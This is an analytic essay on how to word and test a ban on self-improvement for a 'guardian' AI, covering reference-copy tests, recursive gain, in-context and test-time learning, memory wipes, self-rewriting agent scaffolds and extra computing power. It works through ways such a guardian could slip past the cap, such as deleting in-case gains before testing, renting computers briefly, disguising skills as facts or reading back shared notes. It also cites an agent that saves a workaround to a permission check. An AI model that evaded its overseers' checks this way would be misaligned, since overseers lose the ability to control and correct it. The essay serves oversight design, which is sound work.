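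Wide intervals are a problem even without cheating. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval as 5 to 66 hours and explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little evidence of where its ability ended. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to the news site The Decoder. If horizons double every four months, as METR's original chart indicated, a cap with a margin wide enough to absorb this uncertainty could allow about ten months of progress, the time it would take to grow from 12 to 66 hours.

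METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research, based on other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise places the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. An overseer could judge a guardian the same way, but the rule would then depend on expert judgement as well as a score.

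Test scores may also be a poor guide to performance outside the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary from November 2026, argues that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much shorter horizons than benchmarks suggest, because real work is messier. If so, the guardian might exceed a cap based on benchmarks without gaining much practical ability. That would be inconvenient, but less serious than a test understating a gain, which would leave people unprotected.

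### Gained and revealed abilities

A score can rise because the testers have become better at testing. Suppose a guardian scores 40 in planning in January, then scores 60 in June when a tester words the questions differently. The guardian may have gained an ability since January, or the new wording may have revealed one it already had.

Sunehag's framework suggests a way to test this. Under the framework, a hint given during a task counts as *assistance*, and a change counts as *learning* only when something the system acquired earlier and kept reduces the work it needs to do. Testers can separate the two by changing one component and holding everything else fixed. The guardian's makers would store a copy on the first day and give it the June questions. If the copy also scores 60, the ability was already there. If it scores 40, the guardian gained the ability after January.

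The number of attempts also needs to be the same. In one of Sunehag's examples, one version of a model produces a correct answer on 10 per cent of its attempts and another on 40 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, the first needs 22 attempts and the second needs 5. If the test allows one attempt, the second version scores four times as high. With 22 attempts and a reliable way to pick out a correct answer, the first already succeeds nine times in ten, so the second can do only slightly better. Greater reliability is still an improvement for a guardian, which may have only one chance to stop a project.

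Keeping a stored copy of a system doesn't prove that testers have found all its abilities. Sunehag calls a test *complete* if it passes every output that meets the real goal, and *sound* if every output it passes meets that goal. Failing a complete test shows that a system lacks an ability only if the system fails with every permitted input, within a stated amount of work. There are far too many possible wordings and hints to try them all. Marking cheats as failures brings a test closer to being sound, which helps when testers want proof of competence. A cap depends more on completeness, because when a test wrongly rejects a good plan, the overseer misses an ability that the system has.

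A revealed ability is not an improvement, and the guardian shouldn't count as having broken the clause because somebody rephrased a question. A revealed ability can be just as dangerous as a gained one, though, because the makers trusted the guardian based on incomplete findings. A cap at a planning score of 40 would treat the two alike, but a prohibition on *self*-improvement should distinguish them, so the better test is whether the guardian now outscores its stored copy. The makers then need a separate rule for when operators should restrict or switch off a guardian whose newly discovered abilities are too great.

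### Forbidding only recursive gains

Drafters could avoid many of these disputes by prohibiting only recursive improvement. The guardian could then repair its photograph search or adjust its planning, and the rule would apply only if it became better at improving itself. Sunehag gives a definition precise enough for such a rule. A round of improvement shows *positive recursive gain* when it meets two conditions:

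1. The old version helps to produce the new one, in the sense that changing some part of the old version would change how the new one comes about.
2. The new version can make a comparable further improvement with less work than the old one needed, or a larger improvement with the same work and outside information.

Let w(r, q) be the least work that version r needs to achieve an improvement of size q. The new version r′ meets the first half of the second condition if w(r′, q) < w(r, q). Sunehag measures each improvement relative to the version that makes it, because reaching a fixed level of performance can become easier without the next improvement becoming easier. If the gains continue over successive versions, Sunehag calls the process recursive improvement.

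The definition's second condition needs both routes. If a version needs 1,000 computing steps to make an improvement of a fixed size, its successors can reduce that number at most 999 times. A longer series of gains must include larger improvements or a change in the outside information the system receives.

METR has tried to measure something close to this kind of efficiency. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and human workers achieve the same improvement. METR used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated, with great uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 on each 1 per cent gain in speed. Six AI models then worked on an already highly optimised entry, with up to $10,000 each. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, while two older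 models made no real progress. This shows that some models are better than others at improving an AI system, but it does not establish recursive gain, because the experiment did not test whether the older models helped to make the newer ones.

A ban on only recursive gains would still let the guardian improve itself a great deal. Suppose it can raise its planning score by 5 points with one unit of computing work, but each further 5 points takes twice as much work as the last. Five rounds require 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 units and raise the score from 40 to 65. None of the rounds shows recursive gain, because each new version needs more work than the previous one to make a comparable improvement. A guardian with enough computing power could continue for a long time.

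Growth without recursive gain can still be fast. Sunehag points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even as comparable improvements need more and more work, if more workers or computers take part. When machines take over research tasks from people, an improvement can take fewer human hours but more computation, so the same round could pass or fail depending on which of the two the rule counts.

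A single large gain could defeat the cap. Suppose the guardian retrains itself once on a unique store of data, and its planning score rises from 40 to 90. The data are now used up, and the next comparable gain would take more work than the first, so the gain is not recursive. The guardian is still far more capable than the system its makers examined. Similarly, Hall's faster machine is far ahead of people because of its speed alone, without any retraining. Hall also notes that even an AI able to build another mind as good as its own need not be capable of unlimited self-improvement.

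The narrower ban addresses the fear of runaway growth, which is one of the two reasons for restraining a guardian. It doesn't address the other, that the makers' findings may go out of date. Recursive gain is more useful as a warning sign, because a guardian could become better at AI research before its detection or planning scores change. The drafters can cover recursive gain by adding skill at improving AI systems to the list of skills with ceilings.

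### A measurable condition

The following wording replaces "improve" with a comparison between the guardian and a stored copy. "The guardian" means the same as in the previous version.

> No part of the guardian may cause the guardian's capability to rise. Capability has risen if, on any skill the makers list, the guardian outscores its reference copy by more than the margin they set for that skill. The list includes improving AI systems and getting around restrictions. The reference copy is the guardian as the makers first switched it on or as the operators last upgraded it. The guardian and its reference copy take the same tests, with the same number of attempts and the same scoring rules. The reference copy runs with the most computing power the makers or operators allowed it at that time, and the guardian runs with all the computing power it can now use.

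Under this condition, the guardian may correct the date on its log files, and it may think longer about a hard case if it stays within its original computing allowance. If it obtains more computers and scores higher as a result, its capability has risen even though its weights and scaffold are unchanged. Small gains also count once they total more than the margin, because the reference copy stays the same until the operators upgrade the system.

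The tests must include tasks that the reference copy fails, because a rise can't be detected if the copy already scores 100. A higher score is a breach only if the guardian caused it, which the overseer must still determine. The cause will be plain in the most common case, where a guardian gets better at detection through its ordinary work because it remembers how earlier projects were hidden. This counts as a breach because the condition has no exception for improvement through experience.

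## Retraining and learning from experience

Drafters could try to prevent learning from experience instead of measuring it, and the clearest rule is "The weights may not change." An overseer can check this by comparing the weight file's hash with the original's. The rule also keeps part of the developers' testing valid, because the deployed network is still the one they tested.

### What training does to weights

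Training is a long series of small corrections. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and each correction has four steps:

1. The model reads some text and gives a probability to every possible next piece.
2. A program compares this prediction with the piece that actually follows and calculates an error.
3. The program works out how fast the error would grow if it increased each weight slightly. This number is the weight's gradient.
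4. The program moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. *Fine-tuning* repeats this kind of update on an already trained model, using a smaller and more specialised set of examples. *Reinforcement learning* uses scores instead of a correct text to copy. The model makes several attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely.

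A model can take part in its own retraining. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, passages from a reading-comprehension dataset and asked it to list the implications of each passage. They fine-tuned the model on the passage and the list, then asked it the questions without the passage. They also used reinforcement learning to improve the lists. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five lists, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each. They then trained the model to write more like the list that had produced the best copy. They repeated this process once, for two rounds in total.

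| What the model had trained on | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| Neither passage nor list | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own list | 39.7% |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own list, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% |

The rise from 32.7 to 39.7 per cent came from learning what the passages said. The further rise to 47.0 came from learning to write better study notes, which is a skill. This skill still helped when the researchers fine-tuned the model on 200 passages at once, though the gain was smaller, from 41.0 to 43.8 per cent. In a second experiment, a model learned to choose its own training settings for visual puzzles, and its success rate rose from 20 to 72.5 per cent. The researchers measured this on eight test puzzles, which they had selected because this kind of training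 could solve them. In the passage experiment, the model gradually lost accuracy on earlier passages as it learned new ones.

A rule against changing the weights would forbid all of this only if it also covered added weights. Zweiger and colleagues used a common technique called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights to add to them, so the original file would still match its fingerprint.

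### Learning with frozen weights

Language models also learn without retraining. If a prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, then asks what goes with 10, a capable model can answer 21. Researchers call this *in-context learning* because the model picks up the pattern from examples in the prompt.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that a prompt has the same effect on the output as a particular change of weights would have. In the networks they study, one layer combines the current word with the words before it and passes the result to a layer that multiplies it by weights W. Let a be the first layer's output without the prompt, and a + d its output with the prompt. The smallest change to W that produces the same result without the prompt is

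ΔW = (W d) aᵀ ÷ ‖a‖²

As an example with single numbers, suppose W is 2, a is 3 and d is 1.5. With the prompt, the second layer gives 2 × 4.5 = 9. The formula gives ΔW = (2 × 1.5) × 3 ÷ 9 = 1, which raises the weight to 3. Without the prompt, the layer then gives the same output, 3 × 3 = 9.

The computer never makes this change, and the effect lasts only as long as the prompt is present. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to every position in a text, and notes that each position has its own equivalent change. One retrained file would therefore not replace the prompt exactly. Still, the rule "the weights may not change" bans only one way of producing an effect that the guardian can also get from a prompt.

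The effect lasts longer if the scaffold saves text and adds it to later prompts. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. Agents with frozen weights worked through the tasks one after another. After each task, a language model judged whether the agent had succeeded, without seeing the correct answer, and the agent stored short notes on what had worked or gone wrong. Before the next task, the scaffold added the most relevant notes to the agent's instructions. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model, the notes raised the success rate from 46.7 to 53.9 per cent and cut the average number of steps from 8.8 to 7.4. The notes helped even though the judge was right only 72.7 per cent of the time in a check on the shopping tasks. A guardian could probably learn this way even if nobody told it which of its operations had succeeded.

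Notes can grow into a library of skills. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes an agent that looks up a written skill, follows it and revises it in light of the result, while the model stays frozen. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) stores experience as code that the agent can run, partly because large collections of written notes go stale and are hard to audit. Everitt and colleagues would not count such learning as self-modification if the library is part of the agent's history. The test clause covers such learning because the clause lists stored memory as part of the guardian.

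### Weights that change during one task

*Test-time training* lies between retraining and in-context learning, because the weights change while the system works on a task. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to work in 2020 on damaged images. Before the model classified an image, a program rotated the image, had the model predict the rotation, and used the error to adjust the weights, without anyone having to label the image.

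Recent versions apply the idea to language models. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) changes only a subset of the weights, called "fast weights", during use. The model in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) keeps training as it reads, compressing a long document into its weights.

The gains within one task can be large. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on single problems. One problem was to write a fast program for a calculation used in predicting protein structures. In each of 50 rounds, the model made 512 attempts, a program timed them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the weights. The best resulting program ran in 1,161 microseconds on an Nvidia H100 chip. The best human entry in an earlier competition took 1,371 microseconds, and the best of 25,600 attempts by the same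 model with frozen weights took 5,390.

Some of that gap may exist because the method also built on its best earlier attempts, while the frozen model started afresh each time. On a math problem posed by Paul Erdős, the frozen model came close to the retrained one and also beat the previous record. But a run costs only about $500, so a guardian could afford to retrain itself for every important case.

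The method returns the winning program, and nobody needs the retrained weights afterwards. If the guardian restored its original weights when it finished, the fingerprint would be the same before and after. The rule must therefore specify whether it applies at every moment or only between tasks. It must also specify which networks it covers. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a system that retrains only a small model, which suggests changes of approach to a much larger model that writes the solutions. Freezing the large model would not prevent this kind of learning.

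### Where a cap should begin

A list of forbidden methods would need a new entry each time researchers invented another way to learn. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) offers a broader term, "self-edit", for a procedure by which a system intends to change itself so that its future version does a task better. The change may affect the system's weights, behaviour in use or scaffold. The term covers every method above, but to apply it, an overseer would have to establish what the guardian intended.

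How long a change lasts is easier to observe. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three forms of improvement, partly by duration. An *episode* here is one run of work on a task, with a beginning and an end.

| Form | What changes | Example in a guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Local improvement | Behaviour within one episode | It notices an error in a plan and corrects it |
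| Persistent adaptation | Behaviour in later episodes too | It saves a note on how a smuggler disguised computer chips |
| Recursive development | The procedure that produces, judges or admits later changes | It rewrites the rule for deciding which notes to keep |

A cap on local improvement would stop the guardian from correcting a draft or learning anything from a prompt, so it could hardly work at all. The cap would also add little safety, because the reference copy can improve within an episode in the same way, and the makers could examine this ability before switching the guardian on. The same is true of test-time training if the makers built the training routine into the scaffold. But the exemption for local improvement depends on episodes ending. If the guardian's whole mission counted as one episode, it could learn for ten years and all of its learning would be local.

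It makes more sense to begin the cap at persistent adaptation, because that is when the guardian starts to differ from the system its makers examined, and the differences can accumulate. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check. This is a single unsafe act if the agent keeps nothing, but if it saves the workaround as a skill and scores well with it, it will use the workaround again, and a model trained on its work may learn it too.

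Recursive development calls for an outright ban. A new rule for choosing notes might not raise any test score when the guardian adopts it, but could make all its later learning more productive. The reinforcement learning in Zweiger and colleagues' experiment was a small step of this kind, since it changed how the model prepared material for its next fine-tuning, though the researchers decided when to run it. Gong and colleagues treat how much of the process a system controls by itself as a separate question. This matters a great deal for a guardian, because it can't complete a round of improvement alone if operators must approve each change before it takes effect.

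### What the guardian has to learn

If the cap begins at persistent adaptation, it covers much of the guardian's ordinary work. Suppose a rival laboratory discovers a training method that needs a tenth of the usual computing power. Until the guardian knows about the method, it will look for data centres ten times too large and miss the project. To recognise the method in use, it has to understand what traces the method leaves in purchases, power consumption and code. By then it may also know how to train a stronger system with a tenth of the computing power, and it could apply that knowledge to itself.

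New attack methods create the same difficulty, because a guardian that understands a break-in well enough to block it can probably carry one out.

A guardian that does not learn will catch a smaller share of projects as methods change. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of the projects that use methods known on the first day and 30 per cent of those that use newer methods. Once half of all projects use newer methods, it catches 60 per cent overall, and the rate keeps falling as more projects switch.

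The operators could study a rival's method themselves and tell the guardian only which signs to look for, such as an unusual pattern of power use. This would limit what the guardian learns, and it should work while the signs stay the same. It works less well against a rival who disguises them, because the guardian would then have to use knowledge of the method to work out what new signs it might leave.

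### Facts and skills

A more general proposal is to let the guardian keep facts but not skills. One workable way for an overseer to tell them apart is to ask whether an item helps with cases it doesn't mention, as a skill would. The makers can check this by testing the guardian on invented countries, companies and machines.

A list of data centres is the easiest example. It helps the guardian find real projects, so it would raise the detection score if the test used real sites. It doesn't change the score on invented sites, so the guardian may keep it.

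This test classifies a new decryption method as a skill, because learning it raises the guardian's score on invented cases. A page of true statements can describe the method completely, which makes it look like a fact, but it lets the guardian read every message that uses the same cipher, including messages it has never seen and perhaps those of its own operators. The guardian may still need the method badly if the evidence of a hidden project is in messages it can't otherwise read. The operators decide whether it may keep the method.

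A better way to plan searches is plainly a skill, but the guardian could record it as a factual statement: "Searches that start from electricity bills find hidden sites sooner." Ouyang and colleagues followed one of their agent's notes as it moved toward this kind of skill. The note began as advice to look for navigation links. It later became advice to recheck identifiers, and finally to compare the agent's options with the requirements of the task. Every version was written text, so a rule that allowed written statements and forbade skills would not have made clear whether the note was permitted.

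Engineers already separate skills from facts in an agent's notes, but they keep the skills. *Memory as Belief* (2026) includes instructions for a model that writes an agent's memories to keep transferable rules, calculation procedures and checks, and to avoid particular names, numbers and answers. A guardian's makers could reverse these instructions and keep only the particulars. They would also need to stop the guardian from sorting the notes itself, since it could benefit from filing a skill as a fact.

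Even with perfect sorting, a model can learn a skill from facts alone. In-context learning works this way. Each pair of numbers in the earlier prompt was a fact, and the model inferred the rule that connected them. A guardian with 5,000 reports of where smugglers hid chips could put a hundred of them into a prompt and learn the pattern. The makers should therefore test the guardian with its stored facts available. If the reports help it with invented cases, its score will rise, even if each report looks harmless.

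### Erasing the memory

The makers could also erase the guardian's memory at regular intervals so that its learning doesn't accumulate. If experience adds about 2 points a month to its planning score and the margin is 5 points, erasing the memory every two months would keep it within the margin.

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured approximately how much worse an agent performs when it can't learn from experience. They tested agents with frozen weights on 97 simulated banking tasks, in which the agent had to find the bank's rules by searching about 700 documents. Each agent attempted every task four times. One agent kept no notes, while another received the correct sequence of actions after each failure and wrote a rule for the next attempt.

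| Model | Average success without memory | Average success with memory and corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 39.7% |

The averages include the first attempt, when the agent had no notes on the task. With memory, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 tasks on its first attempt and 48 on its fourth. Erasing its memory after the fourth attempt would presumably return it to about 26. The evidence is limited, because Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each condition only once. Their corrections were also always right, which a guardian couldn't rely on.

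Notes from other tasks gave the agents little help on a first attempt, perhaps because each banking task depended on its own rule. By the test of invented cases, most of what these agents learned was therefore closer to fact than skill, and a guardian could keep it. The notes in Ouyang and colleagues' experiment did help with new tasks, and that gain of about 7 percentage points is a better guide to what a guardian would lose by giving up skills.

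A guardian's opponents could also exploit a regular schedule of memory wipes. A smuggler whose trick failed in May could try it again after the guardian's memory was wiped in June. Wiping it on random, secret dates would help, but the guardian would still have to learn the trick again.

Erasing only the skills would lose less, but it is difficult. Gong and colleagues point out that agents rewrite and combine their notes, which obscures where an idea came from. Deleting everything derived from one bad note may also remove useful abilities. Learning stored in weights is even harder to remove selectively, because its effects may be spread across the network.

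Lessons can also survive outside the guardian. When Tablan and colleagues let Mistral Large read the notes that Claude Sonnet 5 had built up, its success rate rose from 6.4 to 28.9 per cent, a larger gain than its own notes had given it. A guardian that shared its notes with another system, or wrote them into its reports, could read them back after the erasure.

It seems better to erase after every case and let the operators decide what to restore. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes improvements that a system makes while in use from those that arrive later through a separate, offline process. A guardian's skills could all pass through such an offline process. The guardian would describe useful techniques in its report, and the operators would examine them and include the ones they approved in the next upgrade. They would replace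 the reference copy at the same time. The disadvantage is that a guardian that learned to stop a new attack on Monday would face the same attack on Tuesday without that knowledge, unless the operators worked very quickly.

### The clause with an exception for learning

The amended clause keeps the comparison with the reference copy, including the list of skills, the margins and the limits on computing power. It adds rules about what the guardian may learn and how long it may keep what it learns. Facts must stay in readable notes, because operators can inspect a note much more easily than a change in the weights. If the guardian discovers a new decryption method during a case, it may use the method in that case but must then hand it over. An investigation that runs past the time limit can continue as a new case, starting from the recorded facts.

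> No part of the guardian may raise the guardian's capability more than the permitted margin above that of its reference copy. The tests use invented cases. The guardian takes them with everything it has kept in memory, and the reference copy takes them with only the memory it had when the makers first switched it on or the operators last upgraded it. While working on a case, the guardian may learn by the methods its makers built in, but it must close the case within the time they set. It must then restore its weights, remove any added weights, and delete everything it has learned except its report to the operators and a readable record of facts about particular people, organisations, places, machines and events. It may not consult its old reports or recover deleted material from elsewhere. Only the operators may restore anything else, and they must treat this as an upgrade. The guardian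 may not change how it learns, how it judges what it has learned, or how it decides what to keep.

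## Building tools and acquiring computing power

The amended clause requires the guardian to restore its weights and delete most of what it has learned at the end of each case. But while a case is open, the guardian can build itself better tools or run on more computers, neither of which changes its weights. The tests against the reference copy detect these gains only if the guardian still has the tools or computers when it is tested. For example, if it rents a thousand computers on Monday and gives them up on Thursday, it will get its usual score on Friday.

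### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which players get no instructions and must discover the rules and the aim by trying moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's September 2026 scores in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness saves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses conversations that grow too long.

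| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is 36 points, still very large for one set of weights. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with the maximum. The adapter runs also used 49 per cent fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) where both harnesses solved a game at the same effort setting.

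OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are consistent with this result.

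These scores therefore measure a model and its software together. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, include both in their definition of an AI system, A = (M, H), where M is the model and H is the harness. A change to H can make a very large difference, as it did for Astra, or almost none. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom report that on another set of math conjectures, an agent with a fuller harness did no better than one with minimal tools.

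If a guardian switched on two such settings for itself, its reference copy would still be running without them, so the tests would show a rise that the guardian had caused. Before switching the guardian on, its makers should also test it in the best harness they can find. If they use only a poor one, they may decide to trust a system that scores 63 when a few lines of code would make it score 99.

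### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

People chose the settings for Astra and Sol. A coding agent can make changes of this kind itself, because its scaffold is ordinary code and editing code is its job. The basic loop has three steps:

1. The agent proposes a change to its own scaffold and writes the code for it.
2. A test program runs the changed agent on a set of tasks.
3. The software keeps the change if the score rises.

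Zhou and colleagues write the next system as Aₜ₊₁ = R(Aₜ, F(P(Aₜ))), where P produces a candidate, F returns the candidate with its test results, and R selects what to keep. The model M can stay the same while H changes in every round.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, ran a loop of this kind for 15 rounds, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model. In each round, the best version so far studied the earlier versions and their results, chose an improvement and implemented it. For a task finished within the limits of $10 and 300 seconds, a version earned

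U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost ÷ $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time ÷ 300 s)

A correct answer that cost $2 and took 120 seconds would earn 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.85. The same answer for $1 in 60 seconds would earn 0.925. The loop therefore favoured versions that solved more tasks and versions that did the same work with less computing power.

On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the agent's success rate rose from 17 to 53 per cent. The rate fluctuated between rounds, falling from 47 per cent in round 9 to 27 per cent in round 13, then reaching 53 per cent in round 14. During the run, the agent wrote itself a faster file editor and a tool for finding where a program defines a name. The run cost about $7,000.

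The rise needs some discounting because, as Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge, their five-minute time limit probably lowered the starting score, and much of the early improvement came from working faster. The agent barely improved on difficult math and science questions. The o3-mini model alone scored 87 and 79 per cent on the two question sets, while the agent that could call on it started with an average of 76 per cent. They suspect that crude reasoning aids in a scaffold can interrupt a model that already reasons well.

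*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger design. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove that a rewrite was useful, whereas this system only tests it. Any new version that runs and can still edit code enters an archive, even if its score is lower, because a later version may build on it. The system picks parents from the archive, favouring versions with high scores and those with few offspring. Starting from an agent with two tools, a command line and a file editor, it made 80 new agents on each benchmark. The best raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent, and on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

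Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced ones. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents never got to improve others. In the other, the system kept no archive, and each agent built only on the latest version. The full system beat both. The first comparison suggests that the edited agents had become better at editing, which bears directly on recursive improvement. The system could not edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

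A version's test score is a weak guide to how well it will improve itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, judged each version by how its descendants performed, and found a better coding agent than the Darwin Gödel Machine did, using 2.38 times less processor time. An overseer who watches only a guardian's coding score could therefore miss a version that codes no better but produces much better descendants. Wang and colleagues also moved a scaffold they had developed with GPT-5 mini to the larger GPT-5, where it matched the best agents designed by people. So an improved scaffold could still be useful after the operators replaced the guardian's weights.

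*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a single program in which both the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes can be edited. The experiments below gave each method 100 rounds. In one task, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, it wrote the reward function, or scoring rule, used to train a simulated four-legged robot. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are medians of five runs on test tasks.

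| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the improving part fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The first zero is misleading because the starting agent failed to give its answers in the required format, and part of the later gain came from learning to do so. The lead over the hand-adapted machine is not statistically significant. The experiment does support the claim that agents can learn general methods of improvement. The improving parts that developed on these two tasks also helped produce better agents for grading math solutions, where the original improving part had achieved almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish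 unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The models stayed frozen, and the tests and the rule for choosing parents also stayed fixed in the main experiments.

The existing clause forbids a guardian to change how it learns, which covers Hyperagents, and any lasting gain above the margin is a breach. But a guardian could run a loop like this inside a single case. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an agent, Live-SWE-Agent, that changes its scaffold, especially its tools, while working on a software problem. If a guardian did the same and deleted the changes when it closed the case, it would pass its next test.

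### What more computing power buys

Extra computing power can let a model work longer on each attempt at a problem. A model that writes out its reasoning can write more, check the steps and start again if they fail. In the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6 per cent at medium effort to 62.7 per cent at maximum effort, although it scored lower at low effort than at none.

More computing power also allows more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose a guardian has a 5 per cent chance of breaking a smuggler's cipher in one attempt. The probability that ten attempts all fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the chance of success is about 40 per cent. With 50 attempts it is about 92 per cent. The guardian will know when it has succeeded, because the message becomes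 readable.

A plan for persuading a government to close a laboratory has no such check. If the guardian writes 50 plans, of which 5 per cent are good, and picks one at random, its chance of picking a good one is still 5 per cent. A fallible checker would improve that chance. If it passes every good plan and wrongly passes one bad plan in 20, about 2.5 good plans and 2.4 bad ones would pass on average, so the guardian would pick a good one about half the time. Writing 500 plans would hardly help, because the numbers of good and bad plans that pass would increase in the same proportion.

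*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports both patterns in real models. On SWE-bench Lite, where test programs can recognise a correct answer, an open DeepSeek model solved 15.9 per cent of problems with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250. On a set of math problems, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share with at least one correct answer from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. But when the usual methods, such as a majority vote, were used to pick one answer, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. Extra computing power would therefore probably help a guardian more with codebreaking than with diplomacy.

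The simple formula also assumes that every problem is equally hard. If each SWE-bench problem had a 15.9 per cent chance of being solved on each attempt, 250 attempts would have solved almost all of them. Brown and colleagues found that the curve c ≈ exp(akᵇ) often fits better, where c is the share of problems solved and k is the number of attempts. A curve through the two SWE-bench results has a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21, and it predicts about 65 per cent at 1,000 attempts. A guardian's makers could use such curves to estimate what it might do with more computers than they can pay for in a test, though some of the measured results were far from the curve.

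One copy would need about three weeks to make 50 attempts of ten hours each, while 50 copies running in parallel would finish in ten hours. This creates a problem for any cap that applies to each copy separately. Suppose the makers set a ceiling of 10 per cent for breaking into protected networks, and each copy succeeds 5 per cent of the time. Every copy complies, but if their attempts were independent, at least one of 50 copies would get in 92 per cent of the time. Copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots, so the true figure may be much lower, but the makers won't know it unless they test the copies as a group.

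### Epoch's Erdős runs

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows that the benefit of more attempts can be uneven. On 1 September, Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs, so success is easy to recognise. Epoch gave each of five models one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two problems and the other four solved none. Epoch also made less systematic attempts with Astra, which brought its total to five.

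| | Benchmark run | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per problem | One | Two to five for most problems |
| Budget per attempt | $300 | Often larger |
| Agent setup | Fixed | Varied |
| Total cost | About $20,000 | Over $220,000 |
| Problems solved | 2 of 68 | 5 of 68 |

Spending 11 times as much solved two and a half times as many problems, but the agent setup and the number of attempts also changed, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of computing power. The amount spent on each attempt seems to have mattered as well as the number of attempts. Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, ranging from $363 to $1,384, so repeated attempts within the original limit might never have solved them.

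The problems also differed greatly in difficulty. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, while Adamczewski and Bloom count 172 attempts on 56 other problems without success. Including the attempts on the five problems it solved, Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7 per cent. If every attempt had had a 7 per cent chance of success regardless of the problem, Astra should have solved about a dozen different problems instead of five.

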